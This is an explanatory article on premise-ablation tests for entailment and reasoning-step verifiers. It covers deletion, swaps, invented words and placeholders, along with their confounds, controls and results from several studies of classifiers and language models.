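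The tester also shuffles the premises of the same 200 steps. The verifier still accepts 190, so it rejects 10 after shuffling, compared with 80 after deletion. Suppose it rejects 6 steps in both cases. Then it rejects 74 only after deletion and 4 only after shuffling. A McNemar test, which Madiraju uses for comparisons of this kind, uses only these 78 steps and computes how likely such a lopsided split would be if deletion and shuffling were equally likely to change a verdict. The probability is far below one in a million. The verifier therefore responds to missing premises, although it still accepts 60% of the steps after deletion.

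To find out whether plausibility explains the 120 retained steps, the tester needs a measure of each conclusion's plausibility. McKenna and colleagues get one by asking the verifier model, without showing it the premises, whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown. Using the same model matters because a conclusion that is common in one model's training data may be rare in another's. A classifier that accepts only pairs of texts can't be asked this question, so the tester has to use a different language model, whose judgements may not match what the classifier has learned.

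Here the tester splits the 200 steps by that answer, counting a conclusion as plausible if the model says it is true:

| Conclusion read alone | Accepted before deletion | Accepted after deletion | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 110 | 95 | 86% |
| Implausible | 90 | 25 | 28% |
| All steps | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The gap is about 59 points, with a margin of error of about 11. The verifier rejects most of the broken steps when the conclusion sounds false and few of them when it sounds true. This is what a verifier would do if it relied on how plausible the conclusion sounded when premises were missing. That doesn't explain why it still accepts 28% of the broken steps with false-sounding conclusions. It could, for example, have a general tendency to accept, or some steps could still have been valid after the deletion.

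The overall rate of 60% depends on this mix of steps as much as on the verifier. If 95% of the conclusions had been plausible, the same verifier would have retained about 83%. An overall rate from EntailmentBank, where nearly every conclusion is plausible, is therefore a poor guide to how the verifier would do on a balanced set.

The split alone doesn't prove that plausibility causes the difference. Steps with familiar conclusions may also have familiar premises, which a model can supply after the tester deletes them. To control for this, McKenna and colleagues also replace the entities in both premise and conclusion with placeholders. "India exports tons of rice" becomes "location X exports tons of food Y", and the conclusion "India exports rice" becomes "location X exports food Y". The logic is the same, but the model can no longer recognise the conclusion as a known fact. In their test,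 GPT-3.5 judged only two of the masked conclusions to be true. If retention falls sharply after masking, recall of the original facts probably caused the high rate.

### A check that needs no labels

Deletion also allows a check on the direction of the change, for which nobody has to know whether the step is valid. Premises describe a set of possible situations, namely all those in which every premise is true. Removing a premise removes a condition, so the set gets larger or stays the same. If the conclusion is true in every situation in the larger set, it is also true in every situation in the smaller one. In symbols, with P′ a subset of P:

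if P′ ⊨ C, then P ⊨ C

If some of the premises entail the conclusion, all of them together do too, so a step that is invalid with all its premises can't become valid when the tester deletes one.

The same holds for scores if they represent the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. Whenever the smaller set entails the conclusion, the larger set does too, so the larger set can't have the lower probability:

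s(P′, C) ≤ s(P, C)

Deletion should therefore never raise the score. If a verifier gives the copper step 0.45 with both premises and 0.70 with "Copper is a metal" alone, it rejects the step with both premises but accepts it with one, so at least one verdict must be wrong. The tester can count such rises over any collection of steps, including unlabelled ones and those the verifier rejected with all their premises. Scores also shift a little when the premises are only reordered, so it makes sense to count only rises larger than those shifts.

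Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. When nobody knows the right output for an input, they check whether the outputs for two related inputs are consistent. For language models, Zhou and colleagues say there is a defect if the inputs are related as required but the outputs are not. Their 20 relations all require the verdict to stay the same, while the deletion check allows it to change in one direction.

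A verifier that scored only plausibility would pass the check perfectly. The check detects verifiers that respond incoherently to premises, and the retention rate detects those that don't respond to them, so a tester needs both.

The rule that deleting a premise should never raise the score holds only for strict deduction. Many verifiers learn a looser standard, under which a new premise can undo a reasonable inference. For example, "The lamp is plugged in and switched on" supports "The lamp is lit", but adding "The bulb is broken" removes that support. Deleting the sentence about the bulb should raise the score. In a set of everyday inferences, a higher score after deletion may be correct, so a person would have to look at each case.

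### Removing premises and parts of the conclusion

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Personalization via Semantic Constraint Verification*, use deletion for a different purpose, to find which parts of a text support a conclusion. They evaluate whether a chatbot's answer is correct and suits the user's interests. The answer is the premise, and a requirement, such as stating the correct fact, is the conclusion. An ordinary inference model scores the pair with a threshold of 0.5.

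One ablation procedure has two stages. The first splits the premise and the conclusion into small units and removes them one at a time. A premise unit is critical if removing it lowers the verifier's entailment score from above 0.5 to 0.5 or below. A conclusion unit is critical if the rest of the conclusion doesn't entail the whole conclusion. The second stage removes one critical premise unit and one critical conclusion unit together. If the score goes back above 0.5, the procedure records the two as a pair, treating the premise unit as the evidence for the conclusion unit.

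For example, a longer version of the copper step has the premises "Copper is a metal", "Metals conduct electricity" and "Metals conduct heat", and the conclusion "Copper conducts electricity and copper conducts heat." Removing any one premise makes the step invalid, so all three are critical. Removing "Metals conduct heat" together with "copper conducts heat" leaves a valid step, so these two form a pair. "Copper is a metal" forms no pair, because both halves of the conclusion depend on it, so removing one half still leaves the step invalid. The procedure would correctly mark it as critical but couldn't identify what it supports.

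Removing units one at a time can also miss evidence. If a text gives two reasons for the same conclusion, each sufficient on its own, deleting either one leaves the other, so neither counts as critical. The second stage misses them too, because it starts from the critical units. Finding such cases requires deleting several premises at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of premises.

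Li and colleagues treat a non-critical premise unit as redundant, but this assumes that the inference model is right. When a score stays high after a deletion, the conclusion may not need the premise, or the model may not be using it. For a verifier based only on plausibility, no premise would be critical, so all of them would count as redundant. A solver or a human judge can separate the two cases by deciding which premises the conclusion needs. If the conclusion needs a premise that is not critical for the model, that is evidence of a fault. Li and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a chatbot's answer about jade discs from Liangzhu burials, but one example doesn't show how often the procedure picks the right evidence.

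### Testing a model that writes the steps

*Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) aims to find which premises each step of a model's written reasoning depends on. It uses 50 problems from ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles that come with proofs, so the right answers are known. The puzzles use made-up categories, with premises such as "Alex is a wumpus" and "Wumpuses are tumpuses", so world knowledge is little help.

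GPT-4o first solved each problem in steps. Nakamura then replaced the main predicate of one premise with an invented word throughout the premises and ran GPT-4o again. A program converted each step's conclusion to a standard form, such as is(Alex, tumpus), and compared the two runs. As a control, Nakamura reworded the premise without changing its meaning, from "All X are Y" to "Every X is a Y". A step counted as dependent on the premise if the substitution changed its conclusion and the rewording didn't. If both changed it, the model was reacting to the wording.

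These results come from comparing the dependencies the method reported with those in the proofs. Precision is the share of reported dependencies that are in the proofs, and recall is the share of dependencies in the proofs that the method reported.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling five answers and checking their agreement | 0.226 | 0.715 | 0.343 |
| Substitution, comparing the raw text | 0.801 | 0.774 | 0.787 |
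| Invented word in all premises | 0.794 | 0.820 | 0.806 |
| Both kinds of substitution, with a filter for knock-on changes | 0.756 | 0.895 | 0.819 |

The main method found 150 dependencies, missed 33 and reported 39 that weren't in the proofs (F1 0.806). Nakamura also reports 100% recall, but only for the 150 dependencies in which the premise supplies the predicate of the step's conclusion. All 33 missed dependencies were on premises that introduce an individual, such as "Alex is a wumpus".

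The method misses these dependencies because replacing a word everywhere can leave the inference valid. If the tester replaces "wumpus" with "zqwumpus" everywhere, the premises become "Alex is a zqwumpus" and "Zqwumpuses are tumpuses". It still follows that Alex is a tumpus, so GPT-4o writes the same conclusion and the method reports no dependency. The copper conclusion also still follows when "drimmel" replaces "metal" in both premises. Changing the word in only one premise breaks the link and exposes many of these dependencies, but it also changes later steps, so the combined method needs a filter.

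This blind spot undermines Nakamura's label of "right answer, wrong reasoning" for the 66% of correctly solved problems that contained a step insensitive to one of its premises. In every case, that premise introduced an individual. A perfect reasoner would also have written the same conclusion after the substitution, so the 66% is not evidence of bad reasoning.

F1 falls to 0.703 if all the outputs the program couldn't parse count as misses. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the reasoner, plain text comparison did as well as the full method (0.874 against 0.872). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from changing the premises and rerunning the model, rather than from how the outputs are compared.

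The same substitutions can also test verifiers, but the expected results are different. GPT-4o could write a new conclusion when the premises changed, so a new conclusion indicated dependence. A verifier receives the old conclusion, so a lower score indicates dependence. If "tumpus" becomes "zqtumpus" in the premises, a reasoner should conclude that Alex is a zqtumpus, and a verifier should reject "Alex is a tumpus". If "wumpus" becomes "zqwumpus" throughout, a reasoner should still write "Alex is a tumpus" and a verifier should still accept it. The audit couldn't use this second substitution to detect a dependency, but it is a useful control for a verifier.

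In Nakamura's tests, 36 of the 39 false reports came from GPT-4o giving slightly different answers to the same problem, even at its least random setting. A prompted language model used as a verifier may vary in the same way. Scoring every original step twice, unchanged, would show how many verdicts flip by chance, and the tester could compare that number with the flips after an ablation. Nakamura suggests running each test three times and taking the majority result.

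## When does the test give the wrong answer?

A premise-ablation test can be wrong in either direction. If the conclusion still follows after the change, a verifier that checks it against the premises will keep its score, and the test will wrongly suggest that it ignores them. A verifier that doesn't make this check may still lower its score if the change makes the input strange or obviously off-topic, so it can pass the test. Running each step several times, as Nakamura suggests, averages out random variation but corrects neither error.

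### The conclusion may not need the deleted premise

People who write explanations often include premises that the conclusion doesn't need. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, measured how often this happens in three collections of human-written explanations. WorldTree explains the answers to school science questions, in six sentences on average. QASC justifies each answer with two facts, and e-SNLI uses one sentence to explain why a photo caption entails a conclusion. Valentino et al. treated each explanation as premises and the correct answer as the conclusion, translated both into formal logic, and put each argument into one of five categories.

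| Category | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, and every premise is necessary | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.4% | 20.4% |
| Valid, with redundant premises | 26.5% | 7.8% | 31.4% | 21.9% |
| Invalid, but a plausible extra premise would fix it | 38.8% | 21.6% | 17.6% | 26.0% |
| Logical error, such as confusing "some" with "all" | 6.1% | 17.6% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| No discernible argument | 16.3% | 35.3% | 9.8% | 20.5% |

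On average, only 42% of the explanations were valid, and just over half of the valid ones had a redundant premise. In WorldTree, about two-thirds of the valid ones did. These figures are rough, partly because the two annotators chose the same category only 72% of the time. Valentino and colleagues also report drawing 100 explanations from each collection, but their percentages aren't whole numbers and exactly match fractions with denominators of 49, 51 and 51, so they are probably based on about 50 explanations per collection.

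Suppose every valid step in a test has four premises, and half of the steps contain one that the conclusion doesn't need. If the tester deletes one premise at random from each step, 12.5% of the steps remain valid. A perfect verifier would still accept them, so its measured attentiveness would be 87.5% instead of 100%.

Real explanations also contain the problem steps described in the previous section, where either of two premises is enough to support the conclusion. One e-SNLI item has the caption "Four people are bandaging a head wound", the explanation "People are bandaging an injured head wound" and the conclusion "People are bandaging an injured head." The tester has to delete both the caption and the explanation to break the step.

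The control is to delete only necessary premises. A solver can identify them in formal logic, as the previous section described, but steps in ordinary English need a human judge. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024) gives such judges a usable definition, in which a premise is redundant if removing it alone does not change the extent of the entailment. Extent matters because the paper's annotators rate on a scale how well the premises support a conclusion, much as a verifier does.

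Their instructions also allow exceptions to the rule that deletion should never raise a score. If a premise gets 3 out of 5 or lower for redundancy, factuality or relevance, the rating for how well the premises support the conclusion can't exceed 4. Deleting a redundant premise could therefore raise the correct rating from 4 to 5, and a verifier that learned from these ratings might correctly raise its score too.

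In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) encountered the redundancy problem with legal citations. They tested language models' own answers to legal questions rather than a verifier's scores. In one task, a model reads an excerpt from a US court decision with the holding (the court's statement of the law) blanked out, and picks the missing text from five options. The researchers replaced the precedent's name in the excerpt with "Doe v. Roe" and changed nothing else. The choice changed in 0% to 21.7% of cases, depending on the model.

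They acknowledge that this may happen because the rest of the excerpt is enough to identify the right holding, which would make the name redundant. Their intervention can't distinguish a model that didn't need the name from one that ignored it. Asking lawyers to do the same task without the name would help, because the examples they couldn't solve would be the ones where the name matters.

### The new premises may support the conclusion too

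A premise swap breaks the entailment only if the new premises don't support the conclusion. McKenna and colleagues checked predicate swaps by hand and found that 9.6% were still entailments by accident and 3.8% were undecided.

A tester can use such a check to correct the result. Suppose a verifier accepts 30 of every 100 swapped pairs. If those include all 9.6 accidental entailments, it wrongly accepted 20.4 of the other 90.4 pairs, or 23%. If the undecided pairs were also entailments and the verifier accepted them all, the rate falls to 19%.

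Accidental entailments matter less when the tester compares plausible and implausible conclusions, since they raise the acceptance rate in both groups. But they may be more common among plausible conclusions if well-known facts tend to be general statements. For example, many premises about geysers and New Zealand, such as "Geysers erupt in New Zealand", would entail the well-known fact "Geysers are found in New Zealand". Some of the gap between the groups would then come from the swaps rather than the verifier. The tester can find out by reporting the hand check separately for each group.

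Photo captions cause a different problem, because two random captions may seem to describe the same scene. Elazar and colleagues dropped SNLI from their Counterfactual Attentiveness Test (*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*) for this reason. The expected label, "neutral", was right for only 70% of the 50 swapped pairs they checked.

One SNLI conclusion described a person in a hat walking over rough terrain with a big bag. Its original caption described a hiker in a red hat with a huge backpack, and the random replacement caption was "A man standing in front of a chalkboard points at a drawing." Elazar and colleagues labelled the new pair a contradiction, because SNLI's annotators assume, where reasonable, that both sentences are about the same person, and nobody can hike and stand at a chalkboard at once. Captions also mention the same few kinds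 of people (man, woman, boy) repeatedly, so such contradictions are common.

The 70% figure makes SNLI look worse than it is for testing step verifiers. A verifier should reject the chalkboard pair whether the right label is "neutral" or "contradiction", so that swap is still a valid test. A swap can fail when the conclusion is vague, such as "A person is outdoors", because a large share of captions would entail it. The 70% figure doesn't show how many of the 15 failures were of this kind. A tester using captions should check by hand whether the new premise entails the conclusion.

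A small hand check can also miss bad pairs. If all 50 sampled pairs are fine, up to 6% of all pairs could still be bad (at 95% confidence). Bad pairs at that rate could explain the whole result if a verifier accepts 5% of the swapped steps, but they hardly matter if it accepts 40%.

Sadhu and colleagues had a similar difficulty in their other tasks, where they asked a model about one legal provision and then about an unrelated one with the same facts. The correct answer can be "no" both times, so a model can be right to answer "no" twice. They repeated the analysis on cases where the correct answers differ, which left 12 of the 30 documents in a task about clauses in confidentiality agreements. Depending on the model, 43% to 50% of verdicts changed on the full sample, and 50% to 67% changed on these documents. Every verdict should have changed on these documents, so the models still failed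 on at least a third of them, although each model had only 10 to 12 usable cases.

On the court cases, the same restriction raised the share for three of the five models and lowered it for the other two. The restriction rules out one reason a verdict might stay the same even when the model reads the premises, but it doesn't always make the models look better.

### The reader may already know the missing premise

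"Copper is a metal, so copper conducts electricity" lacks a premise, but most readers would accept it. The standards behind many verifiers also allow such inferences. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reprints the guidelines for the first two contests in the series that later included NIST's. The first contest counted an inference as true if it was very probable, even if not completely certain. The second let annotators presuppose common knowledge, such as that a company has a CEO and that a CEO is an employee. One of its items required knowing that a country's president is a citizen of it.

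"Metals conduct electricity" is about as well known as these facts. A verifier that learned this standard could correctly keep a high score after the tester deletes that premise. It would be wrong to do so after the tester deletes both premises, because NIST's guidelines don't allow a judge to confirm a conclusion from background knowledge alone.

People who write explanations often rely on background knowledge. In the study by Valentino and colleagues, the largest category was explanations that would become valid with a plausible extra premise. In one WorldTree question, students have to pick the bean plant trait that changes in the environment don't affect. The answer is seed type. The explanation is that seed type is an inherited characteristic, that inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and that an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics.

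Read literally, this argument doesn't prove the answer. The last premise has to mean that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics, and Valentino and colleagues were willing to read it that way. The proof also needs an unstated principle connecting the environment's effects with the effects of a *change* in the environment. Deleting "Metals conduct electricity" leaves the same kind of gap as in this argument, which a person wrote and considered complete.

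A tester can reduce the ambiguity by deleting facts that only the text could supply, rather than well-known generalisations, which only a strict standard requires the premises to include. In the monitor step from Ansari and Liza, a reader could learn that LG34 is a lab monitor only from the premises, so deleting that fact makes the step invalid under any standard.

Steps with false conclusions can also help distinguish a verifier that supplies common knowledge from one that relies on the plausibility of conclusions. "Whales are fish. All fish have gills. So whales have gills" is valid, and its second premise is common knowledge. If the tester deletes that premise, the first verifier should still accept the step, because the missing fact is as familiar as the one in the copper step, but the second should reject it. In the previous section's worked example, the retention rate was 86% for plausible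 conclusions and 28% for implausible ones. Filling in familiar premises could explain that gap only if the deleted premises were more familiar in the steps with plausible conclusions.

The broader control is a written standard for background knowledge that lists what a reader may assume. Human judges should apply it to the steps *after* the deletion, and a prompted verifier should get the same instructions. Otherwise the test may penalize a verifier for following everyday entailment when the test assumes strict deduction. The work involved may be substantial, since *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* gave its annotators directions with more than 30 conditions for a single rating.

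### The verifier may react to an unusual input

A lower score has to be caused by the missing support to be good evidence that the verifier reads the premises. That is hard to establish when the premise field is empty, so Elazar and colleagues decided not to test ordinary classifiers on the conclusion alone.

Comparing two replacements for the premises can show whether a verifier reads them or only reacts to an empty field. Suppose a step scores 0.95 with its premises, 0.20 with an empty premise field and 0.90 with an irrelevant true sentence in their place. The 0.90 shows that the verifier doesn't need relevant premises to accept the conclusion, so the drop to 0.20 was a reaction to the empty field and not a sign of careful reading.

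Deleting one of several premises causes a milder version of this problem because it shortens the input. The tester can replace the deleted premise with an unrelated sentence to keep the number of premises the same. The tester can also add the unrelated sentence to the intact step, as in one of the controls by Zhou and colleagues.

A verifier may give low scores to any text containing "drimmel" because invented words are unusual input. The control is the version from the previous section that uses "drimmel" in both premises, which keeps the link intact.

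### Shared words may be enough to catch a swap

A verifier that only counts shared words can get an attentiveness of 100% without checking inference. Suppose it accepts a step whenever the premises contain at least half of the conclusion's content words. "Copper conducts electricity" has three content words. The original copper premises contain all three if "conduct" and "conducts" count as the same word, and the whale premises contain none. The verifier would therefore accept the original step and reject every random swap of this kind.

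Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but note that such a model would still fail on HANS, a test set that targets reliance on shared words. A simple control is to run a word-counting rule on the swapped steps. If it does as well as the verifier, the swaps were too easy to show anything about reasoning.

The harder alternative is to keep the entities, as McKenna and colleagues did. "Copper is a metal. Metals cannot store electricity" contains two of the conclusion's three content words, so the word-counting verifier would accept it. Matching entity types also matters, because a verifier could reject a nonsensical premise such as "Copper resided in Texas" without checking whether it supports the conclusion.

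These harder swaps are also more likely to leave the entailment intact. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 random swaps on MNLI and found none that left the old label correct, whereas nearly a tenth of McKenna and colleagues' predicate swaps did. The datasets differ, so the comparison is loose, but the tradeoff makes sense because a premise about the same things as the conclusion is more likely to support it. Testers therefore have more need to check realistic swaps by hand. Hand-edited premises like those of Srikanth and Rudinger avoid much of this problem.

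Swaps can also change how common the premise's wording is. McKenna and colleagues found that language models accept a step more readily when the premise's phrase is rarer than the conclusion's, even if the two are unrelated. They control for this by estimating each phrase's frequency from Google's counts of words in books and sorting the swapped pairs by whether the premise or the conclusion is rarer.

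### A placeholder can change a verdict by itself

Testers sometimes replace a premise with a neutral placeholder, assuming the placeholder has no effect of its own. Sadhu and colleagues checked this assumption in their legal audit. In one task, a model decided whether the facts of a case violated an article of the European Convention on Human Rights. In another, it decided whether a US Supreme Court opinion belonged to a given area of law. They asked each question about the real target, then about a real but unrelated one, and then about a placeholder with no legal standing, which they call a null authority. For the human-rights cases, they also reworded the original question without changing its meaning.

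The table shows how often each model's verdict differed from its verdict on the original question, with 30 cases per model.

| Model | Human rights: unrelated article | Human rights: placeholder | Human rights: rewording | Supreme Court: unrelated area | Supreme Court: placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 43.3% | 13.8% | 43.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.0% | 51.7% | 13.8% | 30.0% | 26.7% |
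| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 46.4% | 23.3% | 53.6% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7% | 17.9% | 14.8% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 60.0% | 43.3% |

The placeholder changed between 10% and 52% of the verdicts on the human-rights cases, and between 27% and 43% on the Supreme Court ones. On the human-rights cases, it changed more of both Qwen models' verdicts than a real article did. A changed verdict after a swap is therefore weak evidence that a model used the particular law in the question. Sadhu and colleagues consider the confound unresolved.

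The placeholder is also an imperfect control, because some of the verdict changes it causes may be correct. Nothing can violate a provision that doesn't exist, so a model that found a violation of Article 8 has a good reason to answer "no violation" about the placeholder. Half of the sampled cases had a positive answer, so even a perfect model could change about half of its verdicts. The rewording is easier to interpret because the right answer stays the same, so every change is an error. It changed 14% to 23% of the verdicts, and for every model it changed fewer than the unrelated article did.

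These models were reaching their own verdicts, and a step verifier might behave differently. But the same ambiguity arises if a tester replaces a premise with "[premise removed]". The verifier should reject the step because it has lost its support, and the odd text might also cause a rejection. To check for this, the tester can add the placeholder to a step that still has all its premises. If the score falls there too, the placeholder affects the verdict by itself.

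### How many verdicts change for no reason?

Zhou and colleagues provide the best estimate of this background rate for prompted language models. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on logic problems whose answers were "true", "false" or "unknown". They reordered, repeated, merged or split premises, or added an irrelevant one, none of which changes the right answer. The models' answers still changed in 16.3% of cases on average, from 10.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 21.9% for DeepSeek Reasoner. If one of these models were the verifier, an attentiveness of 20% after a deletion would be barely distinguishable from its response to harmless edits.

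Renaming was worse: when Zhou and colleagues replaced a name or predicate with an arbitrary symbol throughout a problem, the answers changed in 33.1% of cases. In one case, a model's answer to a problem about text-summarisation software changed from "true" to "unknown" after the meaningful predicates were replaced. A low score on a step with invented words may therefore have little to do with a broken link, so the test needs the version with an intact link.

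Faulty rewrites could have inflated these rates. Zhou and colleagues audited 360 of the 4,613 changed answers. GPT-5.4 flagged 54 of them as suspicious, and people who examined those found four rewrites that had altered the meaning and one answer that the software had misread. That is an error rate of 1.4% across the 360. The true rate could be higher, because nobody examined the 306 cases that GPT-5.4 passed, but many more errors would be needed to explain a 16% background rate. Other models may change their answers less often, so testers need to measure the background rate for the verifier they are testing.

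### Attentiveness needs an accuracy figure beside it

A useless verifier can still get a reasonable attentiveness score. One that flips a coin for every step would change about half of its accepted verdicts after any ablation, for an attentiveness of 50%. Its verdicts would change just as often after an order shuffle, and its accuracy on a balanced set would be 50%, so either figure would be enough to identify the problem. Elazar and colleagues likewise recommend reporting standard accuracy with their test, partly because the test gives no meaningful score to a model that always gives the same label.

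Stability controls don't measure whether a verdict is right. In 14% to 22% of the paired problems that Zhou and colleagues tested, depending on the model, both answers agreed but were wrong. A verifier could likewise pass every order shuffle with wrong verdicts. Measuring accuracy on the original steps catches these errors. Accuracy should be measured separately for each of the four combinations of validity and plausibility, for the reasons given in the first section.

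Comparing two verifiers takes extra care because each accepts a different set of steps. A strict verifier might accept only the clearest steps, where a deletion is easiest to notice, while a lenient one also accepts harder steps. Elazar and colleagues repeated their comparison on only the examples where the models had made identical predictions, and the trends stayed the same. Testers can likewise compare verifiers on only the steps that both accept.

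Small samples also make rankings unreliable. Sadhu and colleagues compared six models in pairs on the same 30 human-rights cases and the same 30 Supreme Court cases, for 15 comparisons per set. Only two of the human-rights comparisons and five of the Supreme Court comparisons were significant at the usual 5% level. One remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

### Matching each ablation with a control

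| Ablation | What it can show | Main confound | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all premises | Whether the verifier accepts a conclusion without any support | It may never have received an empty premise field | Use an irrelevant true sentence instead |
| Delete one premise | Whether the verifier detects a missing link | The premise is redundant, or readers already know it | Delete only necessary premises, preferably facts that only the text supplies, and write down what readers may assume |
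| Swap in random premises | Whether the verifier needs premises on the right subject | Counting shared words is enough to catch the swap | Run a word-counting rule on the same steps |
| Swap the predicate, keep the entities and their types | Whether the verifier checks what the premises state about the entities | The new premise entails the conclusion by accident | Check a sample by hand and correct the rate |
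| Write a counterfactual premise | Whether the score follows the premises when they oppose the conclusion | The edit may not change the right verdict as intended | Have a second person label the edited steps without seeing the intended labels |
| Put an invented word in one premise | Whether the verifier follows a link without help from world knowledge | Strange words lower the score | Put the same word in every premise that needs it |
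| Replace a premise with a placeholder | Whether the verifier depends on that premise | The placeholder changes the verdict by itself | Add the placeholder to the intact step, and compare with a paraphrase |

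## What happens when entailment models are given the wrong premises?

In 2023, two groups tested entailment models on premises that didn't support the conclusions. Elazar and colleagues replaced whole premises at random and mainly studied fine-tuned classifiers. McKenna and colleagues changed only the predicate of each premise and studied the largest language models of the time. Both groups found models that kept many of their original verdicts. The classifiers' results depended heavily on the dataset, and the language models' results depended on whether they remembered the conclusion as a fact. These models are now old. Several models from 2025 make almost no errors on small sets of syllogisms, but the newer studies test for the fault differently.

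### Random premises and fine-tuned classifiers

The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test swaps in random premises and counts how many verdicts of entailment or contradiction change. To run it, Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned six model families, in two sizes each, on three entailment datasets. These were RTE, from the first in a series of contests that NIST later ran; MultiNLI (MNLI); and WANLI, which crowdworkers wrote together with a language model.

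The models changed 97% to 100% of their verdicts on RTE and 97.8% to 99.8% on WANLI, but only 46.9% to 81.8% on MNLI. RoBERTa-large changed 100% on RTE, 99.6% on WANLI and 69.8% on MNLI. Its design was the same each time, so the data must explain the difference. But Elazar and colleagues tested each model on the dataset it was trained on, so the results don't show whether MNLI's training examples taught the models to neglect premises or its test examples were easier to judge without them. Testing a WANLI-trained model on MNLI's swapped pairs would help separate these explanations.

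Accuracy was a poor guide to attentiveness. These are the MNLI results for the two sizes of each family:

| Model family | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, large | Attentiveness, base | Attentiveness, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.5% | 86.3% | 74.6% | 64.3% |
| RoBERTa | 86.8% | 90.1% | 73.4% | 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 90.0% | 91.3% | 78.8% | 68.6% |
| T5 | 85.8% | 89.3% | 81.3% | 71.5% |
| Flan-T5 | 86.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 77.1% |
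| T5-v1.1 | 60.9% | 90.5% | 46.9% | 79.4% |

In five of the six families, the larger model was more accurate but less sensitive to the premise. Larger models may be better at picking up cues in the conclusions, but the experiment doesn't test this. T5-v1.1 was the exception because its base version had barely learned the task, getting only 60.9% of the labels right. That version's score of 46.9% is therefore weak evidence about working classifiers. Without it, the lowest MNLI score is 64.3%.

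A step verifier's retention rate could be better or worse than these figures suggest, because the test combines entailments and contradictions. If a classifier labels "Nobody is outside" a contradiction whatever the premise is, the test counts this as inattention, but a step verifier would reject the step with either premise. A verifier would wrongly accept a step only when the label is still entailment after the swap, and Elazar and colleagues don't report those cases separately.

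The MNLI results also help settle a disagreement about whether models ignore the premises. Srikanth and Rudinger found that RoBERTa-base gave the right answer on 73% of their hand-edited SNLI examples, and concluded that models don't ignore the premises. In the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test, RoBERTa-base changed 73.4% of its verdicts on MNLI, and Elazar and colleagues counted MNLI models among the inattentive ones. The tests measure different things, but their results are more similar than the conclusions drawn from them.

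### GPT-3 with more examples in its prompt

Elazar and colleagues also tested language models by prompting alone, without any fine-tuning of their own, and sometimes put worked examples in the prompt. Some of these models had already trained on such data, since T5's developers had fine-tuned it on a collection of tasks that includes MNLI and RTE. Each set of examples had one entailment, one neutral pair and one contradiction. These are GPT-3's results on MNLI:

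| Sets of examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Attentiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 74.9% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 77.4% | 62.0% |

GPT-3 became more accurate with more examples, but it also kept its verdicts more often when the premises no longer supported them. On RTE, however, its attentiveness stayed between 99.5% and 100%.

Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised MNLI's labels during training. That would raise its accuracy on the original pairs but not on the swapped ones, which it can't have seen. Memorisation doesn't explain why GPT-3 scored only 53.7% without examples, unless the examples somehow helped it recall the labels.

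Another possibility is that GPT-3 answered "neutral" too readily when it had no examples. "Neutral" is the expected answer after a swap, so this would raise attentiveness and could also lower accuracy. One comparison in the paper suggests that the mix of labels in the prompt matters only a little. Attentiveness was 69.3% with four sets of examples, half of them neutral, and 66.2% with three balanced sets.

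Not every prompted model had this problem. Flan-T5-XL, trained to follow instructions on 1,836 tasks, reached 89.5% accuracy on MNLI without examples in the prompt and changed 98.9% of its verdicts after swaps. It did better than GPT-3 on both measures, so higher accuracy on MNLI doesn't have to mean less sensitivity to swaps.

Comparing prompted and fine-tuned versions of the same model gives mixed evidence about whether fine-tuning on MNLI causes the fault. Flan-T5-large was 94.8% attentive when prompted and 77.1% after fine-tuning, but the smaller Flan-T5-base rose from 66.5% to 81.8%.

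### Does a conclusion-only baseline predict the result?

Elazar and colleagues trained conclusion-only baselines on the same datasets, which lets them compare the cues in the data with the behaviour of models that also had the premises. On MNLI, the best baseline reached 61.7%, about 26 points above always guessing the most common label. On RTE and WANLI, the best baselines beat that guessing strategy by only 10.5 and 7.4 points.

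Across all the tasks in the paper, including paraphrase detection and reading comprehension, when a model's baseline scored less than 10 points above always guessing the most common label, the model was close to fully attentive in all but three cases. The lowest of the three was at 78.7%. This makes sense, because a model can't learn much from a cue that barely predicts the label.

Strong baselines were much less informative about whether a model attends to its input. On MNLI, strong baselines coincided with inattentive models, but this pattern didn't hold in reading comprehension, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. On SQuAD 2.0, a model that had to answer without the right passage scored up to 98.5%, yet the models trained on the proper input changed at least 97.6% of their verdicts after a swap.

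The SQuAD baseline is an odd comparison, though, because the researchers built it by inserting the right answer at a random place in an unrelated passage. A model could find the answer because it stood out from its surroundings, without learning any cue from the question. MNLI provides a cleaner example. Flan-T5-large had a stronger conclusion-only baseline than BERT-large (61.5% against 57.1%), but its full-input version was also more attentive (77.1% against 64.3%).

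### When the model remembers the conclusion

McKenna and colleagues looked for attestation bias, a fault that doesn't depend on labelled training data. A language model with this bias tends to affirm an entailment because it has memorized the conclusion as a true statement. Their main dataset, Levy/Holt, has pairs of short statements about the same two things, and they used the pairs where the entailment holds in only one direction. For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but the reverse doesn't follow, because a company can own another without having bought it.

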